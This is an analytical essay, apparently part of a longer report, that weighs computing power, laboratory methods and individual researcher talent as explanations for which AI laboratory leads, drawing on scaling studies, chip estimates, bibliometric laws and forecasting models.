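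*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes another reversal, which Petersen and colleagues found after accounting for the decline in disruption scores over the decades when teams grew. The paper describes the question as unsettled. *Two sides of the same coin* links star inventors to team patents with more impact but less novelty.

Even if small teams come up with more of the new directions, that may not decide which laboratory leads. Eight people at Google and the University of Toronto published the transformer for anyone to use. Less than six years later, OpenAI took the lead with GPT-4, a transformer, after spending years learning to build such models at scale.

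## The case that computing power decides

Building large models takes chips, and the leading laboratories have added them very quickly. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. By its estimate, OpenAI used 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. This 17-fold increase in two years is far more than OpenAI's researchers could plausibly have improved.

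People who think computing power decides who leads in AI can accept much of what the other two camps believe, including that some researchers may be far better than others and some laboratories far better organised. But they argue that publications, rumours and job changes spread good methods quickly, so every serious laboratory ends up using much the same ones, while a rival can't copy a data centre. More chips allow a larger final training run and more experiments beforehand, so a laboratory with enough of them will come across most good ideas even if nobody there is especially good at guessing what to try. On this view, a star researcher reduces the number of chips a laboratory needs, but the laboratory could get the same results without her by buying more chips.

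### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested part of this argument in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They asked how much of the difference between models comes from training compute, how much from shared methods, and how much from techniques that only one company has, which they call its "secret sauce".

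They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. A score can't go above 100%, so extra compute adds fewer points near the top. To allow for this, they converted each score *y* into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

where C is the model's training compute. The period term is the same for all models released in one of three periods, each nine months to a year long. The developer term is the same for all models from one company, with separate estimates for ten well-known developers. The model term is whatever remains unexplained.

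The estimate of *b* is 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by *b* gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. A company with a developer term of 0.79 therefore does as well as an average small developer that uses ten times as much compute.

Measured this way, shared progress cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods. The estimates for the second and third periods are almost identical, so the whole gain had arrived by June 2024.

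Mertens and colleagues then calculated how much of the difference in the models' scores each factor explained. They added the factors to the equation in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. Compute explained 32% of the differences across all 809 models and 45% among the ten well-known developers. Company effects explained between 14% and 34%, depending on the set of models, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 14% to 18%. Shared progress explained 3% to 10%. The rest, between 32% and 47%, was specific to individual models.

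Compute mattered much more at the frontier. It accounted for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last period. These percentages come from just two models and depend on the level of compute used as the baseline. The change from one model to the other is easier to interpret.

| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Log-odds |
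|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effects | +0.3 |
| Model-specific effects | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

The score rose from 30% to 85%, and the roughly 5,000-fold growth in compute accounts for more than the entire increase. The negative model term means that GPT-4.5 scored lower for its compute, relative to other OpenAI models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to other Meta models.

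It could also mean that the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is wrong. OpenAI hasn't published one, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations. That is 60 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, though GPT-5 may not have been the larger training run. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high and the rest of the equation stays the same, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model term rises from −1.3 to −0.5, but compute still outweighs everything else. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from that website, and compute remained the main source of growth at the frontier.

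Company techniques mattered more for small, cheap models. Among the well-known developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and company techniques contributed about as much to that as shared progress did. The most efficient developers were Nvidia and Microsoft, whose methods were each worth about 60 times the compute of a small developer. But a company's advantage may not reflect the skill of its researchers, because it also includes good training data and the use of a larger model as a teacher, whose training compute isn't counted in the smaller model's total.

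### Models from the same company

The largest unexplained differences were within companies. After removing the effects of compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, it was 186 times as efficient.

Some of this is deliberate, because a company may tune one model for programming and another for conversation. Some is probably measurement error, since a wrong compute figure looks like a difference in efficiency. But good judgement and luck would also show up here. The developer term is a single average over two and a half years. If a brilliant researcher joined a company in 2024 and improved only its later models, the equation would attribute much of her contribution to those individual models. The study therefore can't rule out that a few people matter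 a great deal.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has the same number of weights as GLM-5.1 but scored 11 points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). However, Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 for longer. The model also produced 43,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task, against 26,000 for GLM-5.1, so some of the improvement came from using more compute for each answer.

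### Growth over time and the gap between rivals

Even if compute accounts for 88% of the best model's score, it need not account for 88% of the leader's advantage. If two laboratories train with the same amount of compute, then under the equation none of the gap between their scores comes from compute, however much of each score compute explains. Similarly, a child's age explains most of her growth since she was two, but not why she is taller than a classmate.

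The leading laboratories are fairly close in compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. If its largest training run was bigger by the same factor, the equation predicts an advantage of only 0.13 in log-odds, enough to raise a score from 80% to 82%. Anthropic could cancel that advantage by using its chips 1.5 times as efficiently, a small difference compared with the 41-fold range within companies.

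Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep the lead without superior access to compute. Their equation supports this for a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute, which would score only about 54% if it were equally efficient and the leader scored 85%. The equation is much weaker evidence that a laboratory with two-thirds of the leader's compute is unlikely to take the lead.

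The study also can't show which of the leading laboratories has the best methods. Its estimate for OpenAI's secret sauce is about ten times the compute of a small developer, but the rough 95% range runs from a fifth to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise.

The data also end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they couldn't measure how much compute those models used while answering. When they included these models, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, although it was still the largest factor.

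### A few inventions or many?

A star researcher with less computing power than a rival might still invent a method that uses it more efficiently. Researchers used to think such gains came from many small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 review of fields such as chess and physics simulation, which found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

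Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a very different pattern in language models. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to work out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, improved it by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for several other improvements, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76, far below the estimated 22,000.

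Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extend that trend to estimate a 352-fold advantage at the compute typical of notable models in 2023.

The other large gain came from dividing compute differently between making a model bigger and giving it more text to learn from. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and others had recommended relatively little extra text as models grew. In 2022, another group found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. Following this advice was worth a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute. Because gains of this kind multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88% of the progress they could reconstruct. (The match with the 88% for GPT-4.5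 is a coincidence.)

This extrapolates from very small models, the largest of which had 29 million weights. The two changes still account for most of the gain when the estimated difference in scaling between the transformer and the LSTM is 25% larger or smaller. But the reconstruction explains only a 3,360-fold gain, so it may miss many inventions. It also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, whose gain is equivalent to ten times the training compute according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues.

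If so much progress comes from two changes, a few people may matter enormously to the field. Their effect on who leads depends on whether their employer can keep the invention secret. At 2017 levels of compute, using the transformer was equivalent to having about 77 times as much compute. The compute used for notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, so rivals without the transformer would have needed roughly three years of growth to catch up, but Google published it. A secret of that size today would matter far more than any difference in chips between the leading laboratories. A typical small improvement would not, although one equivalent to 1.5 times as much compute would be enough to cancel OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic.

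The same findings also support the case for compute. When a method works better at larger scale, the laboratory with the most chips gains the most from it, even if somebody else invented it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. A laboratory could then gain nothing from an invention until it had enough chips to use it.

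A laboratory may also need those chips to recognise a good idea. Later researchers traced the mistaken advice of 2020 partly to the small size of the models Kaplan and his colleagues had tested. Kaplan and Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic, did not lack talent. A laboratory with few chips may try an excellent method and reject it, unless its researchers can tell when the results of small experiments are misleading.

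### Chips and rank in late 2026

The clearest available comparison is between each company's computing power at the end of 2025 and its models about eleven months later. The first column of figures gives Epoch AI's median estimate of that computing power, in millions of H100-equivalents, and the range Epoch considers 90% likely.

| Company | Computing power, December 2025 | Standing on the Artificial Analysis index |
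|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Second, with 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Third, with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | First, with Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 44 for Muse Wonder |
| SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | No model above 50 on October 27 |

The three companies with the most computing power also have the three best models, as one would expect if compute decides who can compete. But the three rank differently on compute than on model quality. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet it now has the highest-scoring model.

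This comparison covers only five companies, so it can't show very much. Epoch AI seldom knows which chips a laboratory has, so it works from figures such as electrical power and spending. It acknowledges some guesswork in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Anthropic has also secured more chips since December. A laboratory growing at OpenAI's 2025 rate could make up the difference between the two companies in about three months.

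The totals also include the chips that run models for customers. OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 it used about half of its computing power to serve them. That left roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. Anthropic would have had as much if it had devoted 73% of its computing power to that work. So Anthropic may not have been behind in the computing power that matters most for making a better model.

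Meta's position is harder to explain by computing power. Its estimated computing power is only 16% below Anthropic's, and the ranges of the two estimates overlap almost completely. Yet Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), far below Anthropic's best model and slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46. Meta had also spent billions on talent, so its position is also hard to explain for anyone who thinks a company can simply buy star researchers. Meta's case best fits the view that organisations decide who leads, although its new laboratory may just need more time.

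Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but only Google is among the top three in models. This is weaker evidence than it seems that computing power doesn't decide who leads, because these companies rent much of their capacity to others. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total. Its own AI laboratory used less than a third of that.

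### DeepSeek and the other Chinese laboratories

Epoch AI doesn't yet publish estimates for individual Chinese laboratories, but the national totals suggest how few chips they have. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If the world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, as Google's share implies, all the companies in China together had about 2 million. That is only slightly more than OpenAI alone used, though Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

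Against that background, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score is impressive. The model even led one of the index's nine tests, which consists of programming and other tasks done through a command line. But its distance from the frontier depends heavily on which tests are used. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October so that private test sets or held-out answers made up 60% of it, Kimi's gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12. On a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

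DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that makes up for a shortage of chips with clever methods, and its V3.2 model nearly matched Grok 4 with far less training compute. In the secret sauce study, however, DeepSeek's apparent efficiency depends on which models are counted. Across all 809 models, DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, the lowest figure of the ten well-known companies and about half of Meta's. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models from well-known developers, their estimates implied that DeepSeek was about seven times as efficient as Meta.

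DeepSeek has since lost ground on the benchmarks. Its V4.1 Flash scored 32 in October, 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. This fits the compute view fairly well, since clever methods brought DeepSeek close to companies with far more chips but haven't been enough to put it in front. It also fits the other views, because a company could fall behind if its rivals had better people or learned to work together better.

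### Success also buys chips

Even a perfect correlation between laboratories' computing power and their rank wouldn't prove that computing power causes success, because a good model attracts customers and investors whose money buys more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic sought more computing power because demand for its models was growing rapidly. If a few researchers had made those models unusually good, their contribution would appear in the next year's figures as an advantage in computing power.

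The same process holds back companies that sell less. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so they would struggle to buy as many chips even if they could import them freely.

Compute still matters. A laboratory that has the money must also build working data centres, and a rival that built them earlier may stay ahead for a while. But a company can also rent data-centre capacity. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, both of which have better models than SpaceX does.

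## How unequal researchers are, and why

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors listed in Chemical Abstracts between 1907 and 1916. The number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 chemists with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. If this rule, now known as Lotka's law, held exactly, 61% of authors would have written a single paper.

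The pattern is still easy to find a century later, though the exponent varies. *MASLD and sarcopenia research (2012–2025)*, a survey of work on liver disease and muscle loss, reports a close fit to Lotka's curve with the same exponent of 2. But it reports that more than 85% of authors wrote only one paper, which would require an exponent a little above 3.

Lotka's curve is a power law, so the few most prolific authors can account for a large share of all papers. Count one credit for each name on each paper. If Lotka's rule held up to 100 papers and nobody wrote more, the most prolific 1% of authors would hold about 19% of the credits, and if it held up to 1,000 papers, they would hold about 38%. The mathematician Paul Erdős, for example, wrote or co-wrote 1,475 papers. Such prolific authors are rarer in a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of the number of papers follows a bell curve.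 But telling the two distributions apart takes more data than Lotka had, as Wang and Barabási (2021) point out in *The Science of Science*.

### What the top 1% contribute

Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) found, in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, that fewer than 1% of the about 15 million people who published between 1996 and 2011 did so every year. These 150,608 people wrote or co-wrote 41.7% of all papers, and 87.1% of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations.

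However, a paper counts towards the 41.7% if even one of its authors belongs to the group. The steady publishers' share of all author credits is a fairer measure. They averaged about 123 papers each in the study, and everyone else averaged about 5, which gives the steady publishers roughly 20% of the credits.

Even the 20% figure depends on who counts as a scientist. More than half the authors in the database published in only one year, and many of them were probably students or doctors who never made a career of research. The steady publishers differed much less from one another. The 99th percentile of that group had 528 papers and the median had 94, a ratio of 5.6, compared with 53 among everyone else. A frontier laboratory chooses its researchers carefully and employs them full time, so they are probably more like the steady publishers than like the 15 million authors as a whole.

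Citations have also become more concentrated. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a study by Nielsen and Andersen of 4 million authors, in which the most cited 1% raised their share of citations from 14% to 21% between 2000 and 2015. They didn't produce more papers per person when credit for each paper is divided among its authors, and their papers didn't have more impact. The most likely explanation is that they put their names on more papers with more co-authors, which would have raised their share of citations without making them better scientists.

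### The dispute over job performance

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) found that researchers' output fits a Pareto distribution, which is a power law like Lotka's, better than a bell curve. Psychologists who study work have usually assumed a bell curve, with most people performing close to the average. The paper fitted both curves to each of 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For researchers, it counted papers in the five leading journals of each of 54 academic fields, and the Pareto curve fitted far better in all 54.

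The bell curve was a weak comparison, though, because it is symmetrical. The counts in this test can't fall below one, since the sample included only people who had published in those journals, so any lopsided curve would have fitted better. The result shows that a few people publish far more than the rest, but not that the distribution is a power law, because a lognormal might have fitted just as well.

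A more basic objection, made in mathbabe's *If you redefine “performance,” magical things happen* (2015), is that the study redefined performance. O'Boyle and Aguinis sensibly left out supervisors' ratings, because employers often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve. They instead used measures like journal papers, award nominations, votes and home runs. Only one actor wins an award even if five were almost equally good, so awards can be very unequal when ability isn't. Places in a leading journal are also scarce. The study is good evidence that countable rewards are heavy-tailed, but much weaker evidence about what employees contribute.

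### Programmers

Programmers are a closer comparison, since much of the work at an AI lab is programming. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls the tenfold difference between programmers with the same experience one of the most replicated results in software engineering. He adds that researchers have also found differences this large between whole teams.

In a 2019 paper, William Nichols of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute disputed what that difference means. In *The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (2020), he explains that most of the differences in his data came from a few very low performances. The other main cause, according to Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball*, was that the same person's productivity varied widely from day to day. With both removed, the gap between top and normal performers was fairly small.

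Day-to-day variation in each person's performance can produce a tenfold difference between equally able people. Suppose 100 equally good programmers each do the same task once. On two days out of three, each takes between 0.6 and 1.65 times her usual time, and occasionally she is much faster or slower (a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.5). The slowest of the 100 will typically take about twelve times as long as the fastest. If they all did the task again the next day, different people would come first and last. Comparing the best and worst results in a single test is therefore a very poor way to measure lasting differences between people.

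The evidence supports the claims that programmers' measured performance differs widely and that very weak programmers are a real danger, but it doesn't establish that some programmers are reliably ten times as good as their competent colleagues. It also covers only part of what researchers do, because these tests measure how well people carry out a given task and leave out research taste, where advocates of stars expect the largest differences. When everyone builds the same program, the best programmer can save at most the time it takes to build, and she gets no credit for noticing that another program would have been more useful.

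### Small advantages that multiply

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, managed a research group at Bell Labs and became curious about how much his colleagues differed. He collected publication records from national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven, and in 1957 reported that the number of papers per person followed a lognormal distribution. (Salaries varied far less.)

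His explanation was that publishing a paper means clearing a series of hurdles. A scientist must find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper and make the changes the journal asks for. If she fails at any of these, there is no paper. Her output is therefore proportional to the product of her chances of clearing each one:

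N ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

If finishing a paper means clearing eight hurdles, a scientist who clears each one 60% of the time completes only 1.7% of the papers she might have written. A scientist who clears each one 90% of the time is 50% better at every step but completes 43%, about 26 times as many. When many independent factors multiply, the result is roughly lognormal, even if no single factor varies much.

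The comparison between these two scientists exaggerates how much a star outproduces her colleagues. Suppose half of all scientists clear each hurdle 90% of the time and the other half 60%. If the eight skills are unrelated, only one scientist in 256 is good at all of them, but the typical scientist is good at four, so the star produces only about five times as much as the typical scientist. If the same people are good at everything, half of all scientists are stars, and each produces 26 times as much as anyone in the other half.

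In Shockley's model, the largest advantages must come from steps that people usually fail, such as finding a good problem, because nobody can be 50% better at a step that most people already manage nine times in ten. That fits what people in AI believe about research taste. But someone else can do many of the other steps, which weakens the idea that stars decide. A laboratory can give a brilliant but disorganised researcher a colleague who finishes things, and together they may produce as much as one person who is good at everything.

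Some of the factors may not be personal. Zener (1970), who built on Shockley's data, used Lotka's counts to estimate how many "environmental factors" go into such a product. In an AI laboratory, access to chips would be an obvious environmental factor.

If the factors are mostly personal and lasting, an employer can identify star researchers from their past output. Identifying them before they have a record is much harder. In the example above, an employer who can test only four of the eight skills might score two candidates the same when one is five times as productive as the other. As in Kremer's model, the employer should look for weaknesses as well as strengths.

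### Luck that compounds

Very unequal careers can also arise among people who began as equals. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how recognition brings scientists more recognition. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, and sociologists also call it cumulative advantage. A scientist whose early work happens to succeed gets more funding, better students and more attention, which makes the next success more likely.

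Suppose two AI researchers are equally able, but one has a lucky first project, and her manager gives her 20% more experiment compute than her colleague. If the ratio of her compute to his grows by another 20% after each later project, she will have about 2.5 times as much compute as he does after five projects. Her results will be better than his, and anyone comparing their records will conclude that the manager was right to give her more.

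Talent and reputation would produce the same records, so researchers need special cases to tell them apart. Wang and Barabási describe a study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives selected biomedical scientists about $1 million a year each. Because the money might improve the winners' later work, the study compared papers they had written before the award with papers by similar scientists who had narrowly missed it. The winners' old papers started to attract more citations after the award. The effect was modest and short-lived, but it was larger when the quality of a paper was uncertain.

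An experiment on Wikipedia gives stronger evidence that success itself changes what people do. Researchers gave "barnstars", small awards that editors give one another, to a randomly chosen group of the site's most productive editors. Median productivity in that group was 60% higher than in the group that received nothing. Twelve of the chosen editors later received 14 awards from other users, while only two editors in the comparison group received any. But a free award that encourages a volunteer is very different from a cluster of chips, so the effect may not be the same size in AI research.

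If cumulative advantage fully explained why some researchers achieve much more than others, nobody could identify future stars in advance, because researchers would become stars only after managers had picked them. Managers would still have good reason to fear losing these researchers, who would by then have the best-equipped groups and the most experience. But the managers could have created other stars by dividing the chips differently.

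### Separating the person from the luck

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to measure how much of a scientist's success is personal. They began by looking at when each scientist's most cited paper appeared. Among 2,856 physicists, that paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Physicists tend to have their greatest success fairly early only because they publish more papers then.

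That sounds like a lottery, in which each paper is a ticket and the people who publish most have the best chance of a big win. But the most prolific physicists' best papers were even more successful than their larger number of tickets would explain. Sinatra and colleagues therefore added one personal number, Q, to the model:

c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years. Q belongs to the scientist and stays the same from paper to paper, while p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. For a scientist with enough papers, one can estimate Q by

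Q = exp(average of ln c − μ)

where μ is a constant that sets the scale for all scientists. Wang and Barabási compare three scientists with about 100 papers each, whose Q-factors are 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. A scientist with a Q of 10 can expect her best paper out of 100 to get about 250 citations. One with a Q of 1.2 can expect about 30, and doubling his output would add only seven.

Q also seems to stay stable over a career. Sinatra and colleagues calculated it separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers each. In 95% of cases, the change was no larger than when they shuffled the order of the papers. Q was better at identifying Nobel laureates than total citations or the citations of the best paper, and the number of papers did worst.

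Luck still matters more than Q for any one paper. Wang and Barabási give the variance of luck as 0.93 and that of Q as 0.21. If these are variances of logarithms, as the lognormal form of the model suggests, Q explains only 18% of the variation between single papers. When one scientist's Q is twice another's, her next paper will beat his only about 69% of the time. Q explains about half of the variation in scientists' average results over five papers each, and about 92% over 50 papers. So the model can help identify the best scientists, but only once they have a long record. In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) extend the model to other creative work and stress that a single hit isn't enough for a high Q.

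Q may be the wrong measure for AI, because it depends on consistently good work and barely rises with one enormous success, even one as important as the transformer. Suppose a scientist has 20 papers with ten citations each. If one of them had 10,000 instead, her total citations would rise 51-fold, but her Q would rise by only 41%, because the formula averages the logarithms of her papers' citation counts.

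It's also risky to read Q as talent. Wang and Barabási's description of it includes expertise and resources, so a scientist who spent her whole career in a rich laboratory could have a high and stable Q for that reason. Simkin's *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on talent. In his model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references. An earlier version of the model didn't match the physicists' careers, but an improved one gives results similar to what Sinatra and colleagues found.

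The same critic, Simkin, also reports in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) that Q has a correlation of just 0.19 with winning a Nobel Prize. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the prizes are so rare. If one scientist in a hundred won, even a score that ranked every winner above everyone else would probably have a correlation below 0.5 with winning.

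### How heavy is a heavy tail?

All of these causes can produce a lognormal distribution. Whether a few people then do most of the work depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output, though people often infer it from the words "lognormal" or "heavy-tailed" alone. Someone one standard deviation above the median produces e^σ times as much as the median person, and someone at the 99.9th percentile produces e^(3.09σ) times as much. The top 1% produce a share Φ(σ − 2.33) of the total, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

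| σ | 99th percentile, as a multiple of the median | 99.9th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Share of the total from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3% |
| 0.74 | 5.6 | 10 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 33 | 103 | 20% |

Statisticians call all three distributions heavy-tailed because extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. In the first row, however, the top 1% contribute only about 3% of the total. The middle row has the same ratio of 99th percentile to median as the steady publishers in Ioannidis and colleagues' count. In the last row, the top 1%'s share is about the same as the share of author credits that those steady publishers held among all 15 million authors. If the variances are read as above, σ for Q is about 0.46, close to the value in the first row.

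In a laboratory of 1,000 researchers whose contributions simply add up, losing the ten best without replacing them would slow progress by about 3% if σ is 0.42, and a rival would need almost three years to gain a month. If σ is 1.5, progress would slow by about 20%, and the laboratory would lose a one-month lead in five months. Even then, the best researcher accounts for only about 5% of the total, so her departure alone would take at least a year and a half to set the laboratory back a month. One person could matter more than that only by also improving other people's work, for example by choosing which experiments they run.

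### Why these counts don't measure an AI laboratory

Nobody outside the frontier laboratories knows which σ applies inside them, and counting papers won't reveal it. A company has good reason to keep its most valuable methods secret, so a researcher may be unable to publish her best work, while a colleague may be free to publish because his results are less useful to competitors. The AI researchers in the census study who left universities for companies published less but earned more. Ioannidis and colleagues likewise found people in industry under-represented among those who publish every year.

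Paper counts can mislead even where people publish freely. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of Wang and Barabási's book, notes that laboratory technicians in some fields have their names on hundreds of papers, though nobody credits them with the ideas. It also describes a 2017 US News ranking of computer science departments that left out conference papers and that the Computing Research Association called "nonsense".

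The laboratories could do better, because they know who proposed each change to a training run, how much compute the tests used and whether the change worked at full scale. But they would still have to adjust for the chips and assistants each person had, and they would have few results to judge by. If luck matters as much in large AI projects as in scientific papers, a researcher who leads two such projects a year would need about two and a half years before her record reflected her ability as much as her luck.

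## How one researcher's judgement adds up to a laboratory's progress

Research taste is the skill of choosing experiments and reading their results. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure it in language models, separates strategic taste (knowing which problems to work on) from tactical taste (knowing how to approach them). Poor tactical taste wastes a few experiments, but people who do everything else well can still lose a year of work to poor strategic taste.

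Taste matters most when experiments are scarce. Suppose a laboratory has 100 plausible ideas for large experiments but can run only ten, and it would learn something from 20 of the 100. Someone who picks at random will typically choose two useful experiments. Someone with better taste might choose three, like the star in Epoch AI's example, and so get 50% more useful experiments from the same chips. If the laboratory could run all 100, it would learn the same things whoever chose, so better taste would make no difference.

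The other researcher would need 15 experiments instead of ten to match her. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final training runs. Running 50% more experiments would therefore have cost it more than $2 billion. But she would be worth that much only if she chose every experiment in the company.

Experiments do seem to be scarce. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers discussed how far advanced AI could speed up their field, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. They saw designing and prioritising experiments better as ways around it.

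Hiring more equally good researchers may not help much. Epoch AI describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas independently and each finds a fixed share of those that remain. If the first researcher finds half of the ideas within reach, the second finds a quarter and the third an eighth. In this model, someone who can find ideas that the others can't is very valuable, but a second person with the same ability adds less. If a laboratory has three equally good researchers and loses one, the share of ideas it finds falls from 87.5% to 75%, a loss of one seventh rather than one third. In practice, researchers can agree to search in different areas, which makes losing any one of them matter more.

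Researchers acquire taste largely by seeing experiments succeed and fail, and their taste goes out of date as methods change. So a star has to keep seeing new results to remain one. Her closest colleagues have seen many of the same experiments, which should make them better replacements than outsiders with equally impressive records.

### A model of a laboratory

The AI Futures Model, which a group of forecasters published in December 2025, puts numbers on these ideas. Its main purpose is to predict when AI systems will take over AI research, but it includes a simple account of how a laboratory makes algorithmic progress:

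research effort = T × X

X = (α × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ)

T is the average research taste of the staff. X is experiment throughput, the rate at which the laboratory completes experiments. It depends on experiment compute C and coding labour L, and α sets the weight of each. The powers 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns, so four times as many programmers do only about twice as much. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because a single number, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are perfect substitutes at ρ = 1 and complements when ρ is below 0. The forecasters' median guess is −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements.

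The model multiplies everything else by taste, so doubling taste doubles research effort. If α is a half and the two terms in the brackets start out equal, doubling the number of programmers raises research effort by 19%, and doubling experiment compute raises it by 25%. However, the forecasters assumed that taste has this multiplying effect, and they describe many of the model's numbers as intuitive guesses.

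They assume that taste follows a lognormal distribution and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. This corresponds to σ = 0.42, which is a fairly mild inequality.

A survey of 12 people gives the lognormal shape some support. In a lognormal distribution, each standard deviation of ability multiplies taste by the same factor, whether a researcher is near the middle or near the top. The forecasters compared how much taste rises per standard deviation above the 90th percentile with how much it rises per standard deviation above the median. The median ratio was 1.01 if they assumed 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they assumed 100, both close to the expected value of 1. They advised taking this "with a huge grain of salt". The survey collected opinions, which nobody has checked against the results of real experiments.

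Two of the forecasters had run another small survey, described in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better choice of experiments. That factor is close to the 3.7 in the later model, but the two surveys may share biases, since people in this field hear the same stories about star researchers.

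### Does the average hide the people who set direction?

The model's most obvious weakness is that it averages everyone's taste. Critics pointed out that the top 0.3% of researchers probably contribute much more than 0.3% × 3.7 of a laboratory's taste, because they decide what other people work on. One of the model's developers replied that the team had planned to replace the average but hadn't got to it in time.

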